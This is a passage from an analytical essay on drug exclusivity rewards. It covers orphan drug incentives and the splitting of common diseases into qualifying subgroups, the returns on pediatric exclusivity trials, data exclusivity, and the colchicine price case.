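Orphan drug exclusivity adds nothing while a strong patent holds, and it may add nothing after the patent expires, because many rare diseases have too few patients to attract a competitor. Bagley and colleagues found that, of drugs approved between 1984 and 2010, 27 percent of orphan drugs faced generic competition by the end of 2017, compared with 50 percent of other drugs. A generic manufacturer may never recover the cost of entering a small market, since the original company can cut its price as soon as a copy appears. A drug company lawyer quoted in Managing IP's *Market exclusivity not right protection to incentivise orphan drug development* said that exclusivity is "not really great protection".

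The seven years of exclusivity are therefore worth most for a drug with no strong patent and enough patients to interest a rival. Old drugs often fit this description. Doctors had prescribed amifampridine for Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, a rare disease that weakens the muscles, for about 30 years before companies put it through formal trials. After European regulators approved it as an orphan drug under the name Firdapse, its price rose from $1,600 to $60,000 a year.

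The case for rewarding this work is that nobody else was likely to pay for the trials, since a company can't easily recover the cost of studying a drug that others are free to copy. Exclusivity can fill that gap in the patent system. But a company got the same reward whether it discovered a new treatment or confirmed what doctors already knew, and patients and insurers paid the higher price either way.

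### What the act changed

The steep rise in US orphan drug approvals after the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 does not show how much the act achieved. In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, Yin (2006) counted new clinical trials for 1,023 rare diseases that doctors had recognised before companies had any reason to invent new ones. Companies started an average of 11 trials a year between 1981 and 1983 and 72 a year between 1984 and 1994. Comparing only these two averages would mislead readers into crediting the act with a sixfold increase.

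But trials for 148 somewhat more common diseases, which did not qualify, also rose, from 19 to 70 a year. If trials for rare diseases had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 41 a year, so the extra growth is about 75 percent. Yin's regression, which makes the same kind of comparison, gives 68 percent.

Relative to more common diseases, new trials for rare diseases rose by 182 percent in the first three years and by less than half as much later. Yin attributes the early rise to companies testing compounds they had already shelved as unprofitable. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, the effect then mostly faded. It lasted longer for diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, where trials rose by 183 percent over the whole period. (Yin reports 83 percent, but the paper's formula gives 183.) This group included only nine diseases, so the estimate is imprecise.

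*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) reports the same pattern and attributes it to the tax credit, which lowers the cost of trials but doesn't increase sales. If a disease has only a few hundred patients, the company may still lose money even when the cost of trials is halved.

The main weakness of these estimates is that Yin had only three years of data from before the 200,000 limit took effect. New trials for rare diseases had already risen from 7 to 16 a year during that time, so some of the later growth might have happened anyway. But when six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, lost their eligibility in the early 1990s because too many people had them, new trials for them fell by about 30 percent. The act seems to have increased research, although by much less than the number of approvals suggests.

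The European Commission's 2020 evaluation of the EU regulation was more modest, crediting it with about 20 of the roughly 140 orphan medicines authorised by then. On that estimate, about six in seven of the rewarded drugs would have reached the market without it. The figure is uncertain because the evaluation had to estimate what companies would otherwise have done, but even if it were three times as high, most of the rewards would still have gone to drugs that would have reached the market anyway.

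### Was it the exclusivity or the tax credit?

A government that wants to offer exclusivity as a reward would learn more from exclusivity's share of the Orphan Drug Act's effect than from the total effect. Yin's comparisons can't separate that share from the tax break's, because a disease that qualifies for one benefit qualifies for both. Yin attributes the effect to the tax break and leaves exclusivity out of the economic model, reasoning that most orphan drugs can be patented. But The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* reports that drug makers commonly name exclusivity as the most important benefit.

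Both could be right about different companies. A large company with taxable profits can use the credit immediately. A start-up with no profits has to carry the credit forward, but it can tell investors straight away that its drug has a claim to seven years of exclusivity. Gorry and Useche (2018), in *Orphan Drug Designations as Valuable Intangible Assets for IPO Investors*, found that orphan designations did more than patent applications to attract investors when biotech companies went public. Investors may have been responding to all the benefits of designation, though, not just exclusivity, or to the FDA having looked at the drug.

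The 2017 US tax law offers a way to separate the effect of exclusivity from that of the tax credit, because it halved the credit and left exclusivity unchanged. If exclusivity is what drives research on orphan drugs, that research should have held up after the change. But the same law also cut corporate taxes generally, which complicates the comparison. Europe is a weaker test. The EU offers exclusivity without a common tax credit, but companies often develop the same drugs for the United States, where they can claim one.

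The evidence on patents suggests that the tax credit provided most of the incentive to develop patented orphan drugs. Exclusivity may have been decisive for unpatented ones, but nobody can reliably estimate its effect.

### Splitting a common disease

Because eligibility under the act depends on the number of patients, a company can make a drug eligible by choosing which patients to include. Yin calls this "balkanization". Suppose a drug works against a disease that affects 300,000 Americans. The company defines a severe form that affects 180,000, runs its trials only in those patients and applies for designation. If the trials cost $100 million, the credit at today's rate is worth $25 million.

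After approval, doctors can still prescribe the drug to the other 120,000 patients (off-label use), but the company can't advertise it for them. Suppose each patient is worth $1,000 in profit and the advertising ban costs the company 15 percent of its off-label sales. The company loses $18 million but still gains $7 million overall. For a disease with 3 million patients, the same approach would cost the company more than $420 million.

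With these invented numbers, splitting is profitable for diseases with up to about 350,000 patients. Under the old 50 percent credit, it would have been profitable for diseases with up to about 510,000. A larger reward therefore makes it profitable to relabel work that is further from what the reward was meant to encourage.

In Yin's data, as expected, the share of trials aimed at qualifying subgroups rises sharply around the 200,000-patient limit and declines for diseases with more than 500,000 patients. The clearest evidence comes from the six diseases that outgrew the limit. Trials for the whole diseases fell, while trials for subgroups small enough to qualify rose nearly fourfold, as companies that had lost the benefit for a disease sought it for subgroups.

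Orphan drugs approved for a subgroup of a common disease had about four times as many prescriptions as other orphan drugs approved for the same number of patients. They were also less likely to contain a new active ingredient.

By June 2003 the FDA had made 1,228 orphan designations, 286 of them for subgroups of common diseases. One of these subgroup designations was for Spheramine, Titan Pharmaceuticals' treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease. Yin uses it to illustrate the problem of defining what qualifies. Titan could have expected the treatment to help other Parkinson's patients too, but an outsider can't tell what the company believed.

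Some subgroups evidently reflect real differences between patients. Companies gain nothing under the act by splitting a disease that is already rare, yet new trials for subgroups of rare diseases rose from 4 in 1989 to 36 in 1993. Yin estimates that artificial splitting accounted for about 25 percent of the trials the act generated. At least 10 percentage points of that were trials that companies would have run anyway under another label. The remaining 15 points were new research, but on drugs whose real markets were too large to need the subsidy.

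Those estimates use trials up to 1994. Splitting has since become easier because doctors can now classify a cancer by its mutations as well as by the organ where it started. Bagley and colleagues quote physicians at Johns Hopkins University who wrote that "almost any cancer medication can be maneuvered into an orphan disease category". Between 2009 and 2015, 16 percent of orphan approvals were for patients defined by a biomarker, a measurable trait such as a mutation.

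A drug for a genuine subgroup can also be very profitable. Kalydeco treats the 4 to 5 percent of cystic fibrosis patients who have a particular mutation. It changed their lives, and it earned its maker $700 million in 2016. The median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times as much as the median for other drugs. At such prices, a company whose drug treats few patients may not need help, even if it has counted them honestly.

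### Orphan status for best-selling drugs

A company can also win orphan approval for a drug that it already sells to millions of people. Of the 489 orphan drugs approved by the end of 2017, 68 had first won approval for a common disease. The arthritis drug Humira, which had sales of $18.4 billion in 2017, has ten approved uses, four of them with orphan approval. Bagley and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of its 2016 sales were for common diseases.

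One proposed test of such approvals is whether patients with the rare disease start using the drug more. Insurance claims for Humira show that spending on patients with juvenile arthritis and childhood Crohn's disease hardly changed after the drug was approved for those conditions. Doctors were probably already prescribing it to many of these children, since it was approved for the adult forms. But for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval to more than $10 million in the year after.

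The second result suggests that doctors or insurers learned something useful from the new trials. It does not show that the company ran them because of the act, since the company might have sought the approval anyway for a drug with sales of that size. A trial might also be useful even if spending stayed flat. For example, it might lead to a better dose for children who already take the drug, and the claims data would not record that benefit.

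The same problem arises in reverse when a company wins a drug's first approval for a rare disease but sells it mostly for other conditions. The lidocaine patch won approval as an orphan drug for nerve pain after shingles, but 82 percent of prescriptions were for other uses. The company did not need the orphan incentives if it expected those sales, but if it didn't, the sales could not have influenced its decision to develop the patch. The FDA could not tell these cases apart without knowing what the company expected.

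Each new rare use also earns its own seven years of exclusivity, so companies can stack approvals. The leukaemia drug Gleevec has had seven approvals. *The US Orphan Drug Act* counted 352 approved orphan drugs and found that at least 9 percent had become blockbusters. Two-thirds of those blockbusters had two or more orphan designations, compared with about 30 percent of all designated products. Companies have more reason to test a successful drug in other diseases, so stacking did not necessarily cause the blockbusters' success.

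Stacking orphan approvals also protects a drug less than it may appear to, because a second exclusivity period covers only the new use. Once protection for the first use has ended, the FDA can approve a generic for that use alone, and doctors can prescribe the generic for the new use too. Extra approvals are a much stronger barrier to generics if exclusivity covers a whole disease, and for several years it was unclear whether it did.

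### Catalyst and the scope of protection

In 2018 the FDA approved Firdapse for adults with Lambert-Eaton syndrome, which gave its maker, Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, seven years of exclusivity. In 2019 it approved Ruzurgi, another company's version of the same ingredient, for children with the disease. The FDA reasoned that Catalyst's exclusivity covered only the use Catalyst had studied. Catalyst sued, partly because doctors could prescribe Ruzurgi to adults.

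The law barred the FDA from approving the same drug for the "same disease or condition". In *Catalyst v. Becerra* (2021), a federal appeals court held that this phrase covered the whole disease, not just the use the FDA had approved. According to Cooley, the court was not persuaded that Congress had accepted the FDA's interpretation by leaving it alone.

The ruling made a narrow trial much more valuable. A company could study only the easiest group of patients and still keep rivals from selling the same drug to any other patients for seven years. Under the FDA's interpretation, however, off-label prescribing of a rival's version could undercut the company that had earned the protection.

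The FDA applied the *Catalyst* ruling only to the drugs in that case. In a January 2023 notice quoted in JD Supra's *Oliver Twisted Again*, the agency said it would keep tying exclusivity to approved uses in all other matters. This left companies unsure what exclusivity they had earned, because a competitor or patent-holder unhappy with the policy could sue the FDA and rely on *Catalyst*. The agency had sought a change in the law since 2021, according to *FDA's Getting its Fix* (Koblitz, 2026), and Pink Sheet's *Orphan Exclusivity Dilemma* describes an attempt that failed in Congress.

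Congress sided with the FDA in its February 2026 amendment, which limits exclusivity to the "same approved use or indication". Lottering reports in *2026 Budget Law Reshapes Orphan Drug Exclusivity and Reopens Competition* that the change also applies to exclusivity periods that had already begun. If so, some companies now have less protection than the court's reading would have given them. They had little reason to count on that broader protection, since the FDA never accepted the court's reading, but narrowing a reward after companies have done the work makes the government's next promise less valuable.

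A few months earlier, Congress had made orphan status more valuable in another way. A 2022 law allows Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs. The law originally exempted orphan drugs only if they were designated for a single rare disease. Companies objected that a drug could lose the exemption if they studied it in a second rare disease. In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for any number of rare diseases, as long as they have no approval for a common one. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that this would cost Medicare $8.8 billion over ten years.

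The change makes companies more willing to study a drug for a second rare disease, but it also discourages them from seeking approval for a common one. A company whose drug might help a large group of patients could do better by getting it approved only for rare diseases and leaving the larger group to off-label prescribing. Those patients might still get the drug, but without the trials that would show whether it works for them.

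### Choosing a definition

Congress has tried two definitions of an orphan drug, and each failed in a different way. The first required companies to prove that a drug would not recover its costs, which was difficult and expensive, and few companies responded. The second set a limit on the number of patients with the disease, and companies responded both by developing more drugs and by redefining diseases.

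The limit also doesn't direct research towards the diseases that most need it, because a company earns the same seven years of exclusivity for the tenth drug against a rare cancer as for the first drug against a disease with no treatment. By 2022 the FDA had approved 882 orphan drugs for only 392 rare diseases, according to Gomez-Ferreria and colleagues. Citeline, a publisher that follows the drug industry, estimates that existing orphan drugs address just over 5 percent of rare diseases.

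Bagley and colleagues propose returning to a test of economic need and adding a way to recover the tax credit. A company would state the revenue it expected, and the government would take back the credit if actual revenue exceeded that estimate. Japan already requires companies to repay research subsidies once a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen. A company could overstate its costs to qualify, but it would gain less if it later had to repay the credit.

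Exclusivity is harder to take back. A generic manufacturer needs years to prepare a copy, and it can't plan properly without knowing when the protection will end. The original company could therefore keep its monopoly for some time after the government ended the exclusivity. The government also could not easily refund buyers for the higher prices they had already paid.

Yin proposes charging a company a fee when off-label sales of its orphan drug pass a set level. The fee would discourage artificial splitting without requiring the FDA to guess the company's intentions in advance. It would also penalise a company whose drug unexpectedly helped other patients, and might make companies less willing to look for new uses.

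When a government rewards a category of work, it should expect companies to reshape their work to fit. How far they go depends on how much the reward is worth and how much relabelling costs them. The ban on advertising drugs for unapproved uses discourages companies from splitting very common diseases into narrower ones, because a narrow label would cost them too many sales. If a company can sell just as much under the narrower label, only the definition of what qualifies can exclude the work.

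## Exclusivity as payment for tests: pediatric extensions and data exclusivity

The FDA writes out the studies it wants for each drug, so a company seeking pediatric exclusivity does not have to fit its work to a general definition. A company that runs the studies gets six more months of protection from generic competition. Of all the exclusivity rewards in medicine, this one comes closest to paying for an evaluation, because the company earns it by finding out how the drug behaves in children and gets the same six months even if the results are bad.

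### The FDA's written request

Doctors have long given children drugs that companies tested only in adults. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) reports that historically only a quarter of approved US drugs had enough data to support labelling for children. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data but neither required new studies nor rewarded them, and companies did very few. Congress introduced an exclusivity reward in 1997 and renewed it in 2002 in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act.

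The FDA first sends the company a written request that specifies the disease, the number of studies, the sample sizes and the trial design. If the company declines, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested, Government Approved*, it gets no reward, and the FDA can ask for the research to be done under a grant from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. If the company completes the studies, the six-month extension covers the whole drug, including the adult uses that usually bring in most of its sales.

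The FDA controls what the studies look like, but companies largely choose which drugs to put forward. By the end of August 2010, the FDA had issued 394 of these requests, 320 of them after a proposal from the company, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. The agency had granted exclusivity for 173 drugs by then.

KEI (2023), a group that campaigns for access to medicines, calls the reward unusual because companies receive it whatever the research finds. This is a sensible way to pay for a test, because a company that would lose its reward over an unwelcome result would have good reason to design a trial that couldn't produce one. The FDA's job is also easier, since it only has to check that the company fulfilled the request.

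One antidepressant in Li and colleagues' study shows the benefit of rewarding companies for running tests, whatever the results. Its maker ran eight trials, which failed to show that the drug worked in children, and the label gained a boxed warning about suicidal thinking and behaviour. Most of the data behind the FDA's warnings on antidepressants in children came from trials that companies had run for pediatric exclusivity. Companies earn a priority review voucher only when the FDA approves their drug, so a voucher would not have rewarded them for that information.

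But paying for completed trials doesn't guarantee good ones. *Kid Tested, FDA Approved* (Joseph, 2017) found that many pediatric studies provide only weak evidence. Companies submitted 137 trials for the reward between 2002 and 2004. The median trial enrolled 116 children, and the smallest enrolled ten.

### What the trials cost and what they earned

Li and colleagues picked nine of the 59 drugs for which companies submitted studies in those years. They estimated trial costs from the final study reports and from databases of what companies pay for research. To value the reward, they assumed that a company keeps half of its sales after production and marketing costs, pays tax at 30 percent and discounts future income at 8 percent a year. Six months of protection is then worth:

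Reward = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × S ÷ 1.08ᵗ = 0.175 × S ÷ 1.08ᵗ

S is the drug's annual sales after discounts to buyers, and t is the number of years until its protection ends. The formula does not include the trials' cost or findings. The table shows the results in millions of dollars. Trial costs are before tax, while the last two figures for each drug are after tax.

| Condition | Trial cost | Net return | Net return per dollar spent | What the label said afterwards |
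|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 9.9 | 507.9 | 73.6 | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | 49.6 | 242.4 | 7.0 | Not shown to work; suicide warning |
| Brittle bone disease | 11.1 | 207.8 | 26.9 | No change in pain or fractures |
| Asthma and allergy | 20.5 | 178.2 | 12.4 | No concerns about growth |
| Type 2 diabetes | 8.8 | 134.3 | 21.7 | Too little data to recommend use |
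| Resistant tumors | 5.3 | 119.1 | 32.3 | Safety and effectiveness not established |
| Attention deficit disorder | 43.1 | 69.6 | 2.3 | Higher doses gave no extra benefit |
| High blood pressure | 14.8 | 40.9 | 4.0 | New dosing information |
| Bacterial infection | 18.9 | −8.9 | −0.7 | Approved for children, but not for meningitis |

The reflux drug earned the most because it had sales of $3.8 billion a year, although its trials were among the cheapest. The antibacterial's trials cost almost twice as much and gave doctors an approved treatment for children with infections, but its maker lost money on the trials because the drug had sales of only $28 million a year. The antidepressant trials, which produced perhaps the most important warning of the nine, returned about a tenth as much per dollar as the reflux trials.

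These figures probably overstate the reward. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of all 59. Li and colleagues left out the cost of animal studies, of making liquid or chewable versions for children, and of filing with the FDA. They also counted all of a drug's sales during the six months as a gain, although the brand would have kept some customers after generics arrived. If generics had taken only 55 percent of the market, the reflux drug's net return would have been about $276 million, still 40 times the after-tax cost of its trials.

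The formula also shows which drugs sell too little for the reward to cover the cost of their trials. The median after-tax cost was $10.4 million. To cover that, a drug needs annual sales of about $59 million if its protection is about to end, or about $75 million if the end is three years away. If copies take 55 percent of the market, those thresholds rise to roughly $108 million and $136 million. Of the 59 drugs, 23 had annual sales below $150 million, so some of their makers may have barely broken even.

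Critics in Congress proposed halving the extension to three months. Li and colleagues calculate that the reflux drug would still have earned $250 million, while the blood pressure drug's return would have fallen from $41 million to $15 million. A uniform cut would therefore discourage studies of drugs with small sales and still overpay for studies of best-selling drugs. Shortening the extension only for best-selling drugs would work better.

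Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2018 with a larger sample, the 54 drugs that earned pediatric exclusivity between late 2007 and 2012. RAPS reports that companies ran 141 trials with 20,240 children, at a total cost of $4.9 billion. It gives $36.4 million as the median cost per trial, but this is more likely the median cost per drug. The average trial cost about $35 million, and a few very expensive trials should have pulled that average well above the median.

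The median net return was $176 million, according to *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative*, which summarises the study. The median company recovered its costs and earned another $6.80 for each dollar invested. The figure was below 80 cents for a quarter of the drugs and above $12.70 for another quarter. In exchange, 29 drugs gained approval for younger patients, three gained a new use and 16 gained new safety information. Sinha and colleagues thought the information was important but expensive, and suggested that policymakers consider funding the studies directly.

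The mismatch persists among recent cancer drugs. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the extension will bring in $741 million for the maker of ruxolitinib and $42 million for the maker of eribulin. Ruxolitinib needed two trials and did not win approval for children, while eribulin needed three trials. The average trial cost $13 million, so eribulin's extension would barely cover its trials even if all the revenue were profit. Both revenue figures are projections because generic copies are not due until 2027 and 2028.

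Across the four drugs in the study, companies invested $156 million and stood to take in $1.24 billion. The Children's Oncology Group, a nonprofit network supported by the National Cancer Institute, led nine of the 12 trials. Companies paid the network for this work, but taxpayers had helped build the network. Sarpatwari and colleagues suggest that manufacturers reinvest some of the proceeds in pediatric research.

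### Drugs that companies test late or not at all

A reward tied to a drug's sales leads companies to study medicines that sell well to adults. *The economic returns of pediatric clinical trials of antihypertensive drugs* covers nine drugs for high blood pressure that companies studied in children for the reward between 1997 and 2004. High blood pressure is much more common in adults than in children. The trials may have helped children with the condition, but the size of the reward depended little on how many of them there were.

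The program has worked less well for childhood cancer. De Rojas, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *Changing incentives to ACCELERATE drug development for paediatric cancer*, count only 17 pediatric label changes for cancer drugs in its first 20 years. They also describe a group of antibodies that showed early promise against Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects the young. Companies dropped the antibodies when they failed against breast, lung and pancreatic cancer in adults, and six more months of exclusivity are worth nothing on a drug that never reaches the market.

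Older medicines also miss out, because they have no protection left to extend. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that only a third of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for children come in forms suited to a child's age. Most drugs on the list are older or off-patent.

The reward also gives companies little reason to hurry. It begins when the drug's other protection ends, so a company that finishes the trials just before then earns as much as one that finished them ten years earlier, and it pays for the trials later. Sarpatwari and colleagues' dates fit this pattern. The FDA granted pediatric exclusivity for the four cancer drugs in their study 11 to 13 years after first approving them. Doctors who prescribed the drugs to children during that time did so without the trial results.

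De Rojas and colleagues would reward companies in stages instead. A company would earn a first reward for early data that show whether a drug is worth testing further in children, and another for completing the full plan. This would produce evidence sooner and reward a well-founded decision to stop. The regulator would have to specify the early data precisely enough that a company couldn't earn the first reward with a token study.

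With a transferable extension, the size of the reward would depend on the sales of some other drug rather than those of the tested drug. Under either kind of extension, the reward does not depend on the value of the test.

### A legal duty alongside the reward

The US government also requires companies to test drugs in children. The FDA issued a rule requiring such tests in 1998. A federal court struck it down in 2002 because the agency lacked the authority, which Congress then granted in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA’s Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, one question Congress considered in 2007 was why the government should grant exclusivity for studies that the FDA can require.

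The duty seems to have produced more information than the reward. Between 2002 and 2019, 768 products received pediatric label changes, according to *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*. The duty accounted for 63 percent of them, the reward for 21 percent and the two together for 16 percent. Joseph also concludes that requirements did more than incentives to encourage pediatric trials. But a minor change and a suicide warning each count as one label change, so these figures can't show whether the duty or the reward produced more valuable information.

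The overlap between the duty and the reward again raises the problem of additionality. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that companies completed 273 pediatric studies between September 2007 and June 2010, with 151 under the duty alone, 51 under the reward alone and 71 under both. More than half of the studies in the reward program therefore also counted towards a legal obligation. Some of these companies may have done more than the law required, since a written request can ask for extra work, but others may have received six months of exclusivity largely for complying with the law.

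One answer to Congress's question is that the duty has large gaps. It exempts drugs for rare diseases. The FDA can also waive it when a disease does not occur in children, or postpone the studies when a drug is ready for adults. Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024) covers a study by Ian Liu and colleagues of drugs approved between 2015 and 2021. The FDA also has less power to order studies of drugs already on the market, and the written request is most useful for these drugs.

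Congress closed one of the gaps with the RACE for Children Act, which took effect in 2020. The maker of a new cancer drug for adults must now plan studies in children if the drug's molecular target also matters in a childhood cancer. The maker of a lung cancer drug may therefore have to plan such studies, even though lung cancer is almost unknown in children.

Companies are slow to complete even the pediatric studies that the FDA requires. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025) examined 117 drugs whose required studies were due by the end of 2024. Only 64 (55 percent) had any pediatric information from those studies on their labels. A reward gives companies their own reason to finish the studies, while a requirement works only if the regulator enforces it.

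The European Union combines a duty to test medicines in children with a reward for doing so. A company seeking approval for a new medicine must agree on a plan for studying it in children, unless it obtains a waiver. If it completes the plan and updates the label, it gets six more months of protection, whatever the studies show. An orphan drug gets two extra years of market exclusivity instead.

In Europe the rewards have covered only a small part of the cost. De Rojas and colleagues cite an estimate that the European rules cost the industry €16.8 billion between 2008 and 2015, while the rewards were worth about €0.9 billion. Many of the rewards were still to come, because protection on most of the drugs had not yet expired, but the returns were still far lower than in America. Companies in Europe did a lot of testing mainly because they could not otherwise get their drugs approved for adults.

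*Measuring the Patient Health, Societal and Economic Benefits* puts the gross benefits of the research encouraged by the American reward at about $360 billion. If that is anywhere near right, the trials were worth far more than drug buyers paid for them. But that wouldn't show that exclusivity was the best way to pay. The European experience suggests that requiring companies to run trials would have produced many of the same ones, and a grant could have paid for them at cost.

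Li and colleagues had also argued that the trials were valuable. Of their 59 drugs, 20 received an important label change. Twelve turned out not to be effective in children, nine had new safety information and five needed different doses. They infer that doctors prescribing these drugs had previously been making a dosing error or exposing a child to needless risk 34 percent of the time. But 34 percent is the share of drugs with such changes, not the share of prescriptions, which nobody counted.

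### Protection for the test data itself

Pediatric exclusivity protects a company's product as a reward for testing it. Data exclusivity is a more direct reward because it stops competitors from using the test results to get their own products approved. Its length depends on the product and on what the company tested.

| Product or study | Protection | What copies must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| US drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years | The FDA cannot accept an application that relies on the data; 4 years if the applicant challenges a patent |
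| New clinical studies of a known ingredient, US | 3 years | The FDA cannot approve copies for the change that the studies supported |
| US biologic, a drug made in living cells | 12 years | Copies can apply after 4 years but cannot win approval until 12 |
| New medicine under existing EU rules | 8 years, then 2 | Copies can apply after 8 years but cannot go on sale until 10 |

The EU adds an eleventh year if the company wins approval for an important new use within the first eight. The provisionally agreed reform keeps the eight years of data protection but cuts the standard period of market protection after them from two years to one. A company can extend this market protection by meeting certain conditions, such as addressing an unmet medical need.

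During all these periods, competitors can still run their own trials, sell a different drug for the same disease, or prepare a copy for when the protection ends.

The three-year protection restricts competitors the least. Suppose a company shows that an old generic drug works at a lower dose. For three years, the FDA can't approve copies for the new dose, but existing copies stay on sale for the older uses, and doctors can prescribe them at the lower dose. So the company that paid for the study may earn very little from it.

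For new drugs, longer protection does seem to encourage development. Fabian Gaessler and Stefan Wagner, in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (2022), studied projects whose patents were invalidated while the drug was still in development, leaving data exclusivity as the only protection the company could expect. These drugs were less likely to reach the market, especially when the patent was lost early and the developer was a large company.

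This is better evidence than a simple comparison of protected and unprotected drugs, because Gaessler and Wagner used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of losing protection from other differences between the projects. It shows that companies respond to the total length of protection, but not that a year of data exclusivity encourages more research than a year under a patent, or that the extra drugs were worth the higher prices.

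Syed would go much further and replace drug patents with a revised form of regulatory exclusivity. Syed's argument starts from the different risks and costs of finding a compound and testing it. Only about one compound in a thousand gets from the laboratory into human trials, but each attempt is relatively cheap. So Syed thinks many researchers should be able to search at the same time without patents blocking them, even if they duplicate some of each other's work.

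Human trials are the reverse. Between 10% and 20% of the drugs that enter them win approval, and each set of trials is very expensive, so it would be wasteful for several companies to test the same compound. Competitors can also exploit the results at little cost once a regulator lets them rely on the data. Syed concludes that trial data need strong protection and that patents are poorly suited to this, because patent law centres on earlier laboratory work.

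The reward is attractive because it would go to the company that produced the evidence. But existing data exclusivity starts only at approval and can't stop two companies from testing the same compound at the same time. Syed recognises that some mechanism has to prevent this duplication before trials begin. A regulator would then have to decide who gets to run the trials, and what to do about a company that claims a compound and leaves it untested.

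Regulatory exclusivity would still raise prices. The size of the increase depends on what buyers could get before the exclusivity began, and it can be very large, as it was with colchicine.

### Colchicine

Colchicine comes from the autumn crocus, a plant that doctors have used against gout since the sixth century. American companies were selling colchicine pills long before the law required proof that a drug worked, so the FDA had never approved the pills. According to Harvard Medical School, a pill cost nine cents. Since the 1970s, colchicine has also been the standard treatment for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease that causes repeated attacks of fever and pain.

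In 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative to bring old medicines like this through formal review. According to The Rheumatologist, a company that won approval could expect a period of exclusivity and the removal of all unapproved versions from the market.

URL Pharma took up the offer through its subsidiary Mutual Pharmaceutical. It ran a one-week trial of 185 people, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020), and also studied how colchicine interacts with other drugs. In July 2009 the FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, for gout attacks and familial Mediterranean fever, and in October it approved the drug for preventing gout attacks. The company received three years of exclusivity for acute gout and seven years of orphan drug exclusivity for the fever. It also obtained patents that run until 2029, according to Healio's *Colchicine prices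 remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020).

Exclusivity alone would not have removed the cheaper pills, because it stops the FDA from approving competitors and the other manufacturers were selling colchicine without approval. URL Pharma sued them, and in October 2010 the FDA told them to stop making single-ingredient colchicine pills by the middle of November and to stop shipping them by the end of December. Exclusivity then delayed them from returning with approved copies. Together, enforcement and exclusivity gave one company control of a medicine that several had been selling for decades.

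The price of colchicine rose immediately. Ly, Giuriato and Song found in *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* (2023) that the average prescription for people with employer insurance cost $11.25 in 2009 and $190.49 in 2011. Patients' own share rose from about $7 to $39. In 2017 Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, spent $32.2 million on the drug, compared with $2.1 million at the old prices, according to The Hospitalist.

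The price stayed high after the three years ended. In 2019, when more than six companies were making generic colchicine, a generic pill still cost over $4.74, according to The Rheumatologist. Healio attributes the high price partly to the patents. Pills that combine colchicine with another gout drug, probenecid, were not covered by the FDA's action and stayed at about 70 cents throughout, so the ingredient had not become more expensive to make.

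The public did learn something from the studies. Doctors had traditionally given up to 4.8 milligrams of colchicine for an attack of gout, and the trial showed that 1.8 milligrams worked as well with fewer side effects. The lower dose was an improvement because colchicine has no clear line between a safe dose and a dangerous one. The FDA (2010) knew of 169 deaths associated with oral colchicine up to June 2007.

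The new evidence on drug interactions is harder to value. The FDA's *Colchicine (marketed as Colcrys) Information* (2009) described deaths in patients who took normal doses together with drugs such as the antibiotic clarithromycin, and called this a "previously uncharacterized" safety concern. But in a notice the following year, the agency acknowledged that these interactions were already in the medical literature, though the company's studies added specific advice on how far to reduce the dose. The FDA argued that many doctors didn't know about the danger and would learn of it from an approved label.

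The FDA's enforcement of market exclusivity for colchicine doesn't seem to have made doctors less likely to prescribe it with drugs that can interact with it dangerously. Kesselheim, Franklin and colleagues (2015), in *Reductions in Use of Colchicine after FDA Enforcement of Market Exclusivity*, found that doctors prescribed it with clarithromycin as often after the FDA's action as before. Prescriptions with cyclosporine, another such drug, had been falling but stopped doing so. Fewer patients with gout or familial Mediterranean fever started taking colchicine.

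Ly and colleagues estimate that people with gout used 27 percent fewer colchicine pills over the following decade. Part of this drop may be good news, because a course at the new dose takes three pills instead of as many as eight. Patients also used more allopurinol, which prevents attacks. But emergency visits for gout rose by about 40 percent, which suggests the disease was less well controlled. UCLA Health notes that the study had no control group, so something else could explain part of the change. Visits did fall somewhat after new competitors arrived in 2015.

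The company got its longest exclusivity for treating familial Mediterranean fever (FMF), a rare disease. Patients with FMF then had to change brands of colchicine suddenly. *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients* (Jagger and McGonagle, 2013) calls the result a "therapeutic crisis" and reports that patients responded differently to different brands.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, defended the action in a statement that Medical News Today reproduces. She argued that the old standard of care would probably have continued without the agency's review. She may well be right, since manufacturers of a nine-cent pill had little reason to pay for a trial, but the government could have paid for one. The median pediatric efficacy trial in Li and colleagues' study cost $6.5 million. Medicaid's extra spending on colchicine in 2017 alone would have covered several trials at that price.

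When exclusivity pays for tests of a new drug, buyers wait longer for the price to fall. The FDA's use of exclusivity for colchicine was also unusual because buyers lost a low price they already had. A government that pays for tests of products already on sale, including AI models, could avoid this by leaving existing versions on the market and requiring their makers to adopt the new safety information. It would then need another way to pay the company that ran the tests.

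According to The Rheumatologist, 21 drugs won approval under the initiative between 2008 and 2017. Several of their prices rose, though none as sharply as colchicine's. In November 2020 the health department announced that it was ending the initiative.

### Secrecy

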